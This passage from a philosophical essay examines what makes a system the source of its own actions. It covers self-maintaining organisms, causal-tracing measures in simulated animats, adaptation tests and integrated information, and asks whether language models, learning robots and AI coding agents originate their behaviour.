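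This definition is meant to be weaker than a claim about causation, and it leaves out how the system came to be in state S. A diver whose past had fixed her every movement would satisfy it. So would a thermostat, which changes the conditions in the room by switching on the heating. The rest of the definition excludes the thermostat. Barandiaran and colleagues require the system to be a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, helps to keep at least one other going, and would run down on its own. The system must also modulate its interaction with the environment in ways that help to maintain some of those processes, and heating the room does nothing to maintain the thermostat.

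### A bacterium and a stone

The standard example of a minimal agent is a bacterium swimming towards water that contains more sugar. Receptors in its membrane bind sugar molecules and change shape, which sets off chemical reactions that affect how often its flagella, the threads that propel it, reverse their rotation. If the sugar concentration has been rising as the bacterium swims, it tends to keep going. Otherwise, it turns more often. Over time this takes it towards the sugar, even though it has no information about its own position.

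The bacterium meets all three conditions. It produces and repairs its own membrane, so nobody else has to decide where it begins and ends. It changes its interaction with the water by changing how its flagella turn. Swimming towards sugar can go well or badly for it, because it needs the sugar to keep producing itself.

Barandiaran shows how little chemistry this may need by describing a simple protocell, a forerunner of living cells. Inside it, substance A turns into B and waste, and B turns into C and a membrane molecule. C then combines with food to make two molecules of A, so the cycle can start again. The membrane molecules enclose the reactions and control how fast food gets in. If food enters too fast, the cell bursts, and if it enters too slowly, the reactions stop. Each reaction therefore has a right rate, although no designer chose it.

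By contrast, chemical bonds hold a falling stone together without any activity on its part, so it is at most an individual in a weak sense. It can smash a greenhouse roof, but it doesn't use energy to keep itself in existence. Its internal state doesn't change how it interacts with the air and the ground, and there is no standard by which it could fall badly.

A tornado is harder to classify because it affects its surroundings and helps to keep itself going by dissipating energy. But it cannot adjust to keep itself going when the weather changes. Barandiaran concludes that this simple kind of self-maintenance is not enough for agency, since an agent must also control some of the conditions on which it depends.

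The American philosopher Tyler Burge defends the related idea of primitive agency. On his view, a single-celled organism that swims by beating its cilia is acting, even though it has no mind. The whole organism does the swimming, whereas digestion merely goes on inside it.

### Eight criteria in place of a mystery

Those who believe in agent causation have often treated an agent's power to cause things as basic. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, try to say what a system would have to be like to have such a power. They want to answer three objections: that the environment pushes the system around, that some part of the system does the causing, and that its smallest constituents do all of it. They propose eight criteria:

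1. Thermodynamic autonomy. The system has a boundary and stays out of equilibrium with its surroundings. This gives "inside" and "outside" a physical meaning. A receptor can pass on a signal across the boundary without letting any matter through.
2. Persistence. The system lasts long enough to cause something. In place of an unchanging substance, Potter and Mitchell have a pattern that its own activity renews.
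3. Endogenous activity. The system is active without prompting, so outside events can influence what it does without starting it from rest. Chisholm's unmoved mover becomes something that is already moving.
4. Holistic integration. The parts affect one another so much that no single part can count as the cause of what the system does. This is meant to explain how the whole can be a cause.
5. Low-level indeterminacy. The laws of physics don't fix exactly what the system's particles will do next. This leaves room for causes on a larger scale, though randomness alone does not provide them.
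6. Multiple realisability. Many different small-scale states have the same effect. A neuron may fire whenever enough signals reach it within a short time, whatever their exact timing. Potter and Mitchell therefore attribute the effect to the larger pattern, where earlier accounts appealed to a primitive power of the whole.
7. Historicity. Natural selection and learning have given the system's signals a meaning. Sugar means something good to a bacterium because swimming towards sugar helped its ancestors survive. This is how the system comes to have reasons.
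8. Agent-level normativity. Things are good or bad for the whole system, because it is the whole that survives and reproduces. The reasons therefore belong to the agent and not to its neurons or its separate mental states.

Potter and Mitchell think that each criterion is a matter of degree and that the eight work only together. The bacterium illustrates the fourth. The route from its receptors to its flagella looks like a simple chain of causes, but the same sugar can lead to different behaviour depending on the cell's metabolism. Experimenters who hold the metabolism constant may therefore overlook its contribution. This is a good reason not to call the route alone the cause, but the route and the metabolism together may still determine what the bacterium does.

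The fifth and sixth criteria are also less helpful than they may seem. A thermostat responds to the temperature of a room, and countless arrangements of air molecules have the same temperature, so larger-scale causes are not unique to agents. The appeal to openness in physics leaves Potter and Mitchell with the same difficulty that Steward faces about the firing of neurons.

Barandiaran's account does not require the openness. He compares an organism to a sieve. The size of the holes explains why only fine flour ends up in the bowl much better than the path of each grain does. An organism likewise selects among small fluctuations in its parts, which he says may be determined or random. Unlike a sieve, it is made of the things it selects among. But he grants that the whole organization is nothing more than all the parts and all their relations. His account explains how an organism can be a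 source in the moderate sense, but Steward would want more.

The appeal to history is more helpful. Potter and Mitchell distinguish a triggering cause, such as the sugar, from the structuring causes that explain why the bacterium responds to sugar as it does. An explanation that mentions only the trigger leaves out these structuring causes. But most of them occurred in the lives of the bacterium's ancestors, over which it had no control. Natural selection shaped its responses much as the clockmaker cut the wheels of the clock. Relying on this history makes it harder, if anything, to regard the bacterium as an *ultimate* source.

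A system can also maintain itself without having a history of selection, or have such a history without maintaining itself. Suppose that a perfect copy of a bacterium came together by chance. It would swim towards sugar and need sugar to survive, so Barandiaran could say that it acted according to its own norms. On Potter and Mitchell's account, sugar would as yet mean nothing to it, because it would have no ancestors. Conversely, a selection process could shape a machine that did not need to keep itself in existence.

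### The argument that machines are not agents

The case against machines runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent acts according to goals or norms of its own.
2. A thing has goals or norms of its own only if it keeps itself in existence through what it does.
3. Machines do not keep themselves in existence. People build, power and repair them.
4. So machines are not agents.

Barandiaran argues that a theory of agency should not start from robots because, although they can channel energy to change their surroundings, they depend on human agents for their design and continued existence. Barandiaran and colleagues also quote the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that an artifact owes its identity to the people who recognize it, whereas an organism's identity is its own.

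*Naturalizing relevance realization* (2024) goes further and argues that an organism partly determines itself, because the process that maintains its organization has to be driven from within. A dead animal still exchanges matter with its surroundings, as when scavengers colonize it, but the inner source of its life is gone. The paper concludes that agency is "fundamentally not computational" and that nobody can fully formalize an organism. If that is true, it counts against the idea that running a program is enough for agency, but not obviously against every machine, since a machine is also a physical object and its program may not capture everything about it.

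Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, reports on a symposium held in May 2026 by IVADO, a Canadian AI research consortium. Barandiaran argued there that current AI may be intelligence without agency, because it lacks the self-maintaining organization of living things. Marion Korosec-Serfaty, who studies how people work with AI, relied on Aristotle's distinction between natural things, which have an inner source of purpose, and artifacts, which get their purposes from someone else.

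Other speakers were more willing to find some agency in machines. Clémence Bergerot, a doctoral researcher, applied much the same three conditions as Barandiaran to systems that learn from rewards, and thought that such systems met them to a limited degree. The philosopher Jeff Sebo distinguished minimal agency from the kinds that require intentions or reflection. He also warned against holding AI to stricter standards than humans, since biology and upbringing shape humans too. This warning is fair if the objection is that something else made the machines. It is less effective against the second premise, because a human body does keep itself going, whatever made it.

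The third premise may not always be true. Engineers might build a robot that finds its own fuel, replaces its worn parts and falls apart if it stops. Barandiaran and colleagues could then count it as an agent, since they hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary. They allow for other kinds of self-sustaining networks, including habits and patterns of brain activity. Tomczyk's *I Act Therefore I Live?* points out that their three conditions don't mention life, and considers whether groups of people, or people together with machines, might meet them. Potter and Mitchell also allow for agents that are not organisms.

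One can exclude such robots by definition. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* defines agency as, in part, an organism's activity to maintain its life functions. Biologists may find this definition useful, but it can't show that agents must be alive, because it assumes that they are.

### Having goals and starting movements

Even if the second premise is true, a critic can say that self-maintenance explains why a system has goals but not why it originates its movements. The kitten's need for warmth comes from its own body, but its mother warms it. A patient's need to recover is also the patient's own, but the surgeon operates. And the Parkinson's tremors begin in the person without serving any goal. Barandiaran and colleagues themselves treat having goals and originating movements as separate conditions, so a machine's lack of its own goals would not show that something outside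 it triggers everything it does.

They can reply that the two conditions belong together in an action. When the bacterium turns, the organization that gives it a need for sugar also determines how it responds to sugar. A tremor begins in the person but isn't something she does, and a machine without norms of its own might be a source only in that weaker sense. This is a reasonable account of what makes a movement an action. But we explain where the movement starts by how the system controls it, not by how it helps the system survive.

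Many human actions don help the agent survive. A hunger striker who pushes away a plate acts against the needs of her body, but that doesn't mean the movement started outside her. Barandiaran and colleagues allow norms to come from psychological and social forms of life as well as from metabolism, so they can say that she is maintaining something other than her body, such as a commitment. But the more sources of norms their account allows, the less reason it gives us to think that only living things could have norms of their own.

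Suppose two robots have the same sensors, motors and controls, and both turn left to avoid a chair. One has to find its own electricity and repair itself, while a technician looks after the other every night. Perhaps only the first has anything at stake in avoiding the chair. But if the same internal process makes both robots turn, either both turns start inside the robot or neither does.

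## Can we measure whether an action starts inside a system?

To find out whether the two robots' turns start inside them, an engineer could record every signal in both, but even a complete record would not show which signals caused the turns. Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues (2017) make this point in *What caused what?* about AlphaGo, the program that beat human champions at the board game Go. Its engineers could look up every number in its network and still not know which part of the pattern on the board led it to a particular move. The paper therefore introduces a method for finding the causes of a single event in a network, and other researchers have used it to ask how far an action comes from within a system.

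### Tracing an action backwards

The method starts from the later event. Suppose that a unit in a network is on now. We consider every combination of on and off that the units feeding into it could have had a moment earlier, give each combination the same weight, and work out which of them would have turned the unit on. For each group of earlier units, we then ask how much more probable the later unit's state makes the state that the group was actually in. The group with the largest increase is the cause. The strength of the cause, written α, is that increase measured in bits, where one bit is a doubling:

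α = log₂ [ p(earlier state, given the later state) / p(earlier state, with the link cut) ]

If there is only one later unit, cutting the link leaves the earlier state with its original probability. If there are several, we choose the cut that makes the least difference, so that α measures only what the units' joint state adds to their separate states.

Take a device with a light sensor, a memory unit, a lamp and a buzzer, all of which update once a second. The lamp comes on if the sensor was on a second earlier. The buzzer sounds if the sensor and the memory unit were both on a second earlier. The lamp and the buzzer are on now.

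Before we look at the lamp, the probability that the sensor was on is 1/2. Seeing that the lamp is on raises it to 1, so α is 1 bit. The buzzer sounds only if the sensor and the memory unit were both on, which is one of their four possible combinations. Hearing the buzzer therefore raises the probability of that combination from 1/4 to 1, so α is 2 bits. For the sensor alone, α would be only 1 bit, so the pair is the cause of the buzzing.

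If we go back another second, the result depends on whether the memory unit copies what the sensor detected a second earlier or keeps its own setting.

| | Lamp | Buzzer, memory copies the sensor | Buzzer, memory keeps its setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second back | Sensor (1 bit) | Sensor and memory (2 bits) | Sensor and memory (2 bits) |
| Two seconds back | Nothing in the device | Sensor (1 bit) | Memory (1 bit) |

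The copying memory unit looked like an internal cause when we looked one second back, but it was only passing on something that had come in from the room. The other memory unit remains an internal cause however far back we look. But if a technician switched that unit on at the factory, the device is not the ultimate source of the buzzing, just as a clock is not the ultimate source of its striking.

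### Simulated creatures that catch blocks

Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019), in *When is an action caused from within?*, applied this method to "animats", simulated creatures with small evolved networks for brains. An animat lives at the bottom of a grid 16 squares wide and 35 high. Blocks fall from the top, drifting left or right, and the animat has to move sideways to catch blocks of some sizes and avoid others. Its brain has at most eight units, each either on or off: two sensors that detect a block overhead, two motors, and four hidden units. The animats evolved under three conditions:

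- Baseline: catch blocks one square wide and avoid blocks three squares wide, using two sensors.
- One sensor: do the same task with only the left sensor.
- Hard task: catch blocks of widths one and four and avoid blocks of widths two and three, using two sensors.

The animat needs some memory in all three conditions to work out which way a block is drifting, and it needs more in the last two. Juel and colleagues ran 50 populations of 100 animats in each condition for 30,000 generations. By the end, 49 of the 50 baseline runs and 48 of the hard-task runs had reached a success rate of 80 per cent, but only 11 of the one-sensor runs had. The main comparisons include only those 11 one-sensor runs, so they cover only animats that did well with one sensor.

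In one animat, a motor was off because a sensor and a hidden unit had both been on. This causal link had a strength of 1.415 bits, meaning that the motor's state made that earlier state about 2.7 times as probable. The other motor was on because the same sensor had been on and two hidden units had been off, with a strength of 0.415 bits. A unit can therefore be part of a cause by being off. The animat's other sensor was connected directly to both motors, but the wiring diagram alone would not have revealed that it played no part in causing this movement and yet helped cause the same movement later in the trial.

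Juel and colleagues looked one step back from each movement and found that hidden units supplied a larger share of the causal strength in the one-sensor animats than in either of the other groups. This makes sense if an animat with a missing sensor has to rely more on memory. In the hard-task animats, the causes of movements involved more units than in the baseline animats, but the hidden units had less causal strength.

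The researchers then traced the causes of those causes, going back up to fifteen steps or until only sensors remained. This time, both harder conditions differed from the baseline in the same direction, with longer and more varied chains and more total causal strength in both the sensors and the hidden units. But the hidden units' *share* was higher than in the baseline only for the one-sensor animats. Saying that an action "came from within" can therefore mean that most of its cause lay inside the system, or that an influence circulated inside for a long time. A harder task can prolong this circulation without increasing the internal share of the cause.

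The shares depend partly on how the method divides credit. If a cause consists of one sensor and two hidden units, Juel and colleagues credit two-thirds of its strength to the hidden units, even though the sensor may have mattered more. They also leave open whether a cause of a cause is always a cause of the final effect. If a falling branch makes a walker jump aside, and jumping aside keeps him unhurt, it is odd to say that the branch caused him to be unhurt.

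The score measures whether an animat is an inner source of its actions, not whether it could have done anything else. Juel and colleagues deliberately evolved deterministic networks, so an animat in a given state always did the same thing. A striking clock would presumably score very high, since it has no sensors and its wheels turn one another for hours before the hammer falls.

### Would it adapt if its actions had different effects?

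In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose that agents are systems that would adapt their policy (their rule for choosing what to do) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock of the right size may block a pipe as well as any plug. But if the pipe were wider, the rock would stay the same size, whereas a plumber would fetch a bigger plug.

The paper's main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slides the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it heads left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and repeats the trial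 until the mouse has learned this, the mouse will start going left. It would also change direction if the cheese stayed mostly on the right but the ice became so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way.

To make this a general test, Kenton and colleagues distinguish what happens on one occasion, such as where the mouse ends up, from the rule behind it, such as how slippery the ice is. The experimenter changes one rule at a time, in a way the system can find out about, and checks whether the system's own decision rule changes in response.

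Two further checks identify what the system is trying to achieve. If the cheese turned up regardless of where the mouse was, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice, so its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. If its choice had no effect on where it went, it would stop adjusting to the location of the cheese as well, so it had been adjusting for the sake of what its choice would bring about.

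Kenton and colleagues prove that this procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal in a model if five assumptions hold. One is that agents always make the best available choice, which real mice do not. The proof therefore gives a clear standard for ideal agents but does not show how well the procedure would work on distracted or slow-learning ones.

To apply the test to a thermostat, suppose someone replaces its heater with a cooler. When the room gets cold, the thermostat switches the cooler on, and the room gets colder still. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent. But its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They say much the same about a program that learns from rewards, because the training process adapts but the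 finished program usually doesn't.

This test lets people who hold the moderate version of the source view exclude the thermostat without requiring agents to be alive. A thermostat responds to the temperature, but not to what its own switching does to the temperature. However, some simple organisms may fail the test too. If swimming towards sugar began to harm a bacterium, the bacterium might well keep doing it until it died, while natural selection changed its descendants. By this test, the agent would then be the bacterium together with its evolution, which few biologists would be happy to say.

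In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) also treat adaptation as essential to agency, but they look for it in a system's internal workings. A Class I system turns inputs directly into outputs, as the lamp does. A Class II system also has a memory but follows fixed rules, as the buzzer does. A Class III system changes its own rules as a result of what it has done. Kagan and colleagues think only Class III systems can be agents, and they put a simple on/off thermostat in Class I.

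They don't claim that belonging to Class III is enough for agency, and their example shows why. It is a simulated electronic component that gradually adjusts its sensitivity according to its recent activity. The component changes its rules, but not because of anything it achieves by changing them. The mouse's adaptation meets this stricter condition.

### Does the answer depend on who is asking?

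Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the result of their test can depend on which variables the model includes. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory builds the thermometer, and its readings are correct or incorrect. If people measured temperature on a different scale, the designer would have drawn a different blueprint. With all three variables in the model, the test therefore labels the blueprint as the decision and correct readings as the goal. If we leave out the blueprint, the change of scale shows up as a change in the thermometer, and the test labels the thermometer as the decision. If we leave out only the readings, the test labels the thermometer as the goal.

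*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) generalizes from results like this, concluding that nothing is an agent except relative to a "reference frame". The paper starts from the conditions for minimal agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed. It argues that nobody can tell whether a system meets them without first deciding where the system's boundary is, which causal variables to consider, what counts as really pursuing a goal, and what counts as adapting. These choices make up the reference frame, and Abel and colleagues regard them as arbitrary.

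Abel and colleagues contrast a wall knocked over by a wrecking ball with a bird flapping its wings. One could describe falling over as the wall's action, but the energy came from the ball and its operator, whereas the flapping seems to originate in the bird. They think this difference is intuitive but still relative to a frame. Specifically, they claim that in some cases two choices of variables are both plausible, but the system counts as an agent under only one of them. They argue for this philosophically and leave a formal proof to later work.

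A realist about sources believes that whether the bird is the source of its flapping doesn't depend on which variables anyone chooses. Kagan and colleagues object on the realist's behalf that frame-dependence would make agency a property of a perspective rather than of the system. But Abel and colleagues could accept that consequence, so the objection clarifies the disagreement without showing that they are wrong.

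The thermometer example gives the realist a better reply. Kenton and colleagues deny that their three models contradict one another. In the full model, the rule for the thermometer specifies how it depends on the blueprint, while in the model without the blueprint, the rule specifies only which thermometer gets made. In every version, a designer made the choice. Leaving her blueprint out of the model hides her choice but doesn't transfer it to the thermometer. Nor does having two plausible sets of variables in some cases make the choice between sets arbitrary in every case. It is hard to think of a sensible set of variables that would make the wall the source of its own fall.

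The number of agents in a system can also depend on how detailed the model is, which is a harder problem. Kenton and colleagues describe a learning system in which an "actor" chooses what to do and a "critic" estimates how good each choice would be. A detailed model of the system contains two agents with different goals, while a coarser one contains a single agent, and both models are accurate. The realist can reply that the system is one agent made up of two, as a committee might be, but she must then accept that one movement can have several sources of different sizes.

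Whether a cause is internal also depends on where we draw the system's boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr pointed out that a stick in somebody's hand can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it. In the toy device, half the cause of the buzzing is internal if the boundary encloses the memory unit and the buzzer, but none of it is if the boundary encloses only the buzzer. The answer also depends on how far back we look. The bird's energy came from its food, so it did not ultimately originate in the bird, just as the wall's energy did not originate in the wall.

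The realist can accept that whether an event starts inside a system depends on where the boundary is drawn. A suitcase on a train can be at rest relative to the carriage and moving relative to the track, and both facts are objective. Similarly, an event can objectively start inside one boundary and outside another. But the realist still needs a reason to care about one boundary more than the others. Barandiaran offers one, because he holds that a living thing produces its own boundary.

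Abel and colleagues pose less of a problem for someone who believes in ultimate sources, because whether the past and the laws of nature fixed what the woman on the bench did does not depend on the choice of variables. But even Steward needs a boundary around the agent, because she says that the *woman* settled the matter.

### Integrated information

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed as a theory of consciousness, offers another way to find the boundary. Albantakis and colleagues based their method of tracing causes on its principles. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues (2022), in *Only what exists can cause*, apply the theory to free will, roughly as follows:

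1. A conscious experience exists for itself, and not merely for somebody observing it.
2. To exist physically is to have causal power, which means being able both to affect things and to be affected.
3. So the physical basis of an experience must have causal power over itself.
4. Only what exists can cause anything.
5. So people, who exist for themselves, genuinely cause their willed actions, and their neurons and atoms do not.

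The theory uses a quantity called integrated information, written φ, to identify which things exist for themselves. We first work out how far the present state of a set of units specifies the set's own previous and next states. We then cut the set where the cut makes the least difference, and φ measures the information lost. If none is lost, the set is only a collection. In the toy device, the sensor affects the lamp but the lamp does not affect the sensor, so cutting all influence from lamp to sensor loses no information, and the two do not form a single entity. Where sets overlap, only the one with the highest φ counts as an entity, and everything outside it is background.

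Tononi and colleagues hold that a digital computer simulating somebody's brain "would not genuinely exist nor cause", even if it performed all the same functions. On their theory, this depends on how the machine's physical parts affect one another, whatever program they are running. Such a computer would therefore not be the source of anything, however long its internal chains of causes. But the argument does not require a system to be made of living matter, so it does not rule out a machine with different wiring.

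The theory is close to Reid's view that only beings with minds truly cause anything, and it has the same difficulty. The argument needs its fourth step to mean that what doesn't exist *for itself* can't cause anything, which is a stronger claim than saying that what doesn't exist can't cause anything. People who think that water dissolves salt, but not that a glass of water exists for itself, have no obvious reason to accept the stronger claim.

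Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026) raise a different objection in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*. They warn against confusing information with causation, citing Sánchez-Cañizares's *Integrated Information is not Causation* (2023). They also follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl in saying that the language of probability cannot express causal relations.

Defenders of the theory can answer part of this. They calculate their probabilities from what would happen if an experimenter *set* the units to various states, not just from which states tend to follow others. But φ still depends entirely on how each unit responds to the rest. It measures how much we would miss by treating the parts separately, so it does not show that the whole does anything beyond what the connected parts do.

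The boundary may also disappoint source theorists such as Hornsby and Steward, who wanted the source to be the woman. Tononi and colleagues give a set of neurons in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, as an example of a physical basis for consciousness. If that set is the entity with the highest φ, the boundary leaves out the woman's legs and much of her nervous system.

### A second set of laws

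Ohmura and colleagues try to describe a system in which a higher level does something that the lower level does not. They begin by conceding a point to their critics. Temperature cannot change unless the motion of the molecules changes, and philosophers say that such a higher-level property "supervenes" on its base. If a higher-level state X depends only on the base x, so that X = b(x), then we can remove X from any law about what the base does next:

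xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, Xₜ) = p(xₜ, b(xₜ))

On this view, the higher level has no influence of its own. If a desire is just a pattern in the neurons, we can predict the neurons without mentioning the desire.

To avoid this, they add something that is not a function of that base. Suppose that a system contains two neural networks, X and Y, which process a signal one after the other. The result may depend on which comes first. The system also contains a list of symbols that spells out an equation, such as XY = YX, meaning that the order should make no difference. A feedback mechanism measures how far this is from being true and adjusts the connections in both networks until it is true. If the list changes and spells out a different equation, the networks start adjusting again. Slightly simplified, the system follows two laws:

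xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, the error according to the list c)

next c = P(c, w)

Here x is the physical state of the networks, and w stands for other things that affect the list. Ohmura and colleagues say that the law P plays the role of the "I". When the list changes, an action begins, much as a boiler starts when somebody turns up the thermostat, except that the list changes according to a law inside the system.

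All this depends on the assumption that the list changes by its own law, independent of the law for the networks. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge this, since without P the higher level would have no influence. They also maintain that the system breaks no physical laws, because the list can exist in physical form. But if the list is stored in neurons or on a chip, we can describe the list and the networks as one physical state that follows one combined law. The second level is independent only because they left the list out of the base, which Abel and colleagues would call a choice of frame.

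The model also seems to cover a wide range of systems, since an ordinary control program that switched between targets by a fixed rule could satisfy both equations. Ohmura and colleagues acknowledge that it is not yet clear how such a system would come to have *meaningful* goals. They describe a way for the trigger of an action to lie inside a system. They object that tests like Kenton and colleagues' predict behaviour from outside without revealing what starts it. The objection is fair, because two systems could adapt in the same way through quite different mechanisms. But the second law explains what starts the action only by adding another process, whose own earlier states determine what it does next.

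### Running the same moment twice

These quantities measure different things. The causal strength in Juel and colleagues' hidden units measures how far an action originates inside a given boundary, over a limited time. Ohmura and colleagues' second law concerns whether the system's targets, rather than its movements, originate inside it. Kenton and colleagues test for adaptation. Integrated information measures how far a thing is a single whole, which matters for deciding what counts as internal. A system could do well on all of them even if the past had fixed everything it did, so none of them measures ultimacy.

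Researchers could save the complete state of a simulated animat and its surroundings and run the next moment a thousand times, which nobody can do with a cat. Juel and colleagues' animats would make the same movement every time, so they would fail Steward's test despite their long internal causal chains. With a random element added to their networks, an animat might move left in some runs and right in others. The earlier state would then have left the movement open but, as with the thousand treasurers, counting the results could not show whether the animat or chance had settled it.

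## Are AI systems sources, or are they only triggered?

Juel and colleagues measured how much of an animat's movement came from inside it, but they assumed that moving was something the animat did. The philosopher Hong Yu Wong points out in *Interrogating artificial agency* (2025) that these are separate matters. The problem of action is to say which parts of a thing's behaviour are its own doing and which merely happen to it. A woman may raise her hand to greet a friend, for example, or her hand may rise because a magnetic pulse has stimulated her brain. The problem of agenthood is to say whether the thing can act at all. When we are unsure whether it can, Wong thinks we have to settle that first, because if it can't, none of its behaviour is action. Philosophers have mostly skipped this problem because their examples are healthy adults, and hardly anyone doubts that healthy adults can act.

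We can distinguish an answer that a program gave because of what it had learned from one that it gave because of a faulty circuit, but Wong warns that this doesn't show that the program was active in any substantial sense when it gave the first answer. We can also distinguish a clock's normal stroke at noon from a stroke caused by someone bumping the case, but we don't conclude from this that the clock acts at noon.

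Wong describes two ways to find out whether something is an agent. On the architectural approach, we start with clear cases of agents, such as people, work out what inside them makes action possible, and look for something similar elsewhere. Davidson's followers look for beliefs and desires, while many physiologists look for central control of the body, as opposed to reflexes. On the behavioural approach, we watch the thing as a field biologist would watch a new species. In Alan Turing's behavioural test, a machine passes if people who exchange typed messages with it can't tell it from a human being. Daniel Dennett proposed a more abstract test, which is whether we need to take the "intentional stance" towards the thing, that is, attribute beliefs and desires to it, to make sense of what it does.

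The architectural approach may exclude a machine merely because it is built differently from us. The behavioural approach tends to count too many things as agents, since people attribute agency even to triangles and circles moving on a screen. Wong concludes that we need both, because we would withdraw a verdict based on behaviour if we found nothing inside the thing that could support it. If we discovered that somebody in the next room was typing a machine's thoughtful answers, the answers would be just as thoughtful, but their source would be the typist. Anyone who thinks that agents are sources therefore has a special reason to examine how a machine produces its behaviour.

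Wong applies both approaches to ChatGPT and reaches no firm verdict. In one study, people judged GPT-4 to be human 54 per cent of the time, and real people 67 per cent. Researchers still doubted that such a system was an agent, partly because it did badly on the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual puzzles, whereas people who are good at conversation tend to be good at narrower tasks like these too. That reason is now somewhat weaker. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros 2024, revised 2025) reports that AI systems improved so quickly that the puzzles' designers had to release harder versions. Researchers also doubted ChatGPT's agency because they didn't understand how its network produced its output, and higher puzzle scores don't resolve that doubt.

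### What sets each system off

A language model is a large network whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on text. Given a question, it computes a probability for each possible next piece of text. A separate step picks one, and the process repeats until the answer is complete.

A robot vacuum cleaner might instead learn its way round a flat by reinforcement learning. It tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that have led to more reward.

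The last case is an AI agent that has to repair a faulty program. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes how developers build such systems by adding memory, tools and a framework for reasoning to a large pre-trained model. Typically the framework sends the model the task, runs the command the model writes, adds the result to a record, and sends the record back, perhaps hundreds of times in an afternoon.

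| | Trigger | What persists between triggers | What fixes the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, one question | The question | The weights, which answering does not change | The weights, the question and usually a random number |
| Learning vacuum cleaner | Each new sensor reading | Its estimates of how good each action is | The estimates, the reading and some random exploration |
| AI agent repairing a program | The user's request, then the result of each command | The weights, the record, any notes and the changed files | The weights, the record and usually random numbers |

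A language model does nothing between questions. Potter and Mitchell require an agent to be active without prompting, and even a clock comes closer to meeting this condition, because its wheels are always turning. Once a question arrives and the program runs, the model has to produce something. Maud van Lier, in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency* (2023), applies Steward's idea that things are "up to" agents and asks whether a language model can choose not to respond.

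A model can refuse a request in words, or it can output the end-of-answer marker first, so that the user sees an empty reply. But the same process produces both kinds of refusal and every other answer. Steward insists that not using a power is not a way of using it. By that standard, an empty reply does not show that the model could have left its power unused.

Van Lier also argues that a model does not write meaningful text alone. The user has to think of a good prompt, check the result and ask for corrections, so the text comes from a "collaborative agent" of which the model is a dependent part. She takes this idea from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who proposed it for automated cars and weapons. It fits a single question and answer fairly well, but it fits an AI agent less well because the agent may work for hours without anyone checking it.

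The vacuum cleaner's learning gives it something that the language model lacks while it is answering. Suppose it estimates that turning right in the hall is worth 3 and turning left is worth 2, so it turns right. Somebody has put down a rug that keeps the dust from its brushes, and the trip earns a reward of only 1. After each trip, it moves its estimate a tenth of the way towards the reward it received:

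new estimate = old estimate + 0.1 × (reward − old estimate)

The first disappointing trip lowers the estimate for turning right from 3 to 2.8. After seven such trips it is about 1.96, which is less than 2, so the vacuum cleaner starts turning left. The sensor reading in the hall still triggers the turn, but it now leads to a different one because of what the machine's earlier turns achieved. This is why the philosopher Patrick Butlin takes reinforcement learning seriously as a basis for agency. According to Wong's summary of Butlin's 2024 work, reinforcement learning systems learn to produce outputs in a way that is sensitive to how useful they are for getting reward.

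Developers often stop the learning before they sell the machine, which then keeps turning whichever way it last learned to, even if someone changes the rug. A trained agent also may not have adopted its reward function as its goal (*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, 2025). A vacuum cleaner trained only in flats where dust gathers along the walls, for example, might have learned to follow walls rather than to find dust.

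The user's request sets off only the AI agent's first step. The request stays in the record, but it doesn't specify which file to open hours later. By then, the model may write a command because of an error message that its previous command produced. If we draw the boundary around the model alone, every trigger comes from outside, as it does when the model answers a single question. If we include the framework, the record and the files, much of what happens later starts inside.

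This boundary also affects what the system can do. Suppose two companies build AI agents on the same model, but only one company's framework summarizes earlier steps when the record grows too long. That agent may finish a long repair, while the other may repeat its mistakes because it no longer has a record of what it tried. Someone who asks how capable "the agent" is therefore has to say which combination of model and framework they mean.

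An AI agent can also adapt while working, without any change to its weights. If somebody altered the computer so that the usual command for saving a file moved it elsewhere, the agent could look for the file, work out what had happened, and use another command. It would then seem to pass the test Kenton and colleagues propose, at least for changes of this kind, whereas a vacuum cleaner that no longer learned would fail.

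Starting things without a request is not enough to make an AI system a source. A developer can arrange this with a timer that wakes the system every hour to look for faults, and a striking clock also runs on a timer without being an agent. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a 2025 working paper updated in July 2026, Joyce Chai and Peter Railton describe a vacuum cleaner that starts up periodically to check for dust. They are willing to call it an agent of a limited kind, unlike a particle of dust that draughts blow around the room, because it uses outside information and its own resources to accomplish something.

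### Seven chances in ten

The random numbers in the table may seem to offer another way for a language model to be a source. Suppose somebody asks a model whether to take an umbrella, and the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.7 and "No" a probability of 0.3. To pick one, the system takes a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose results look random but follow from a starting number called the seed. If the number is below 0.7, the answer is "Yes"; otherwise it is "No".

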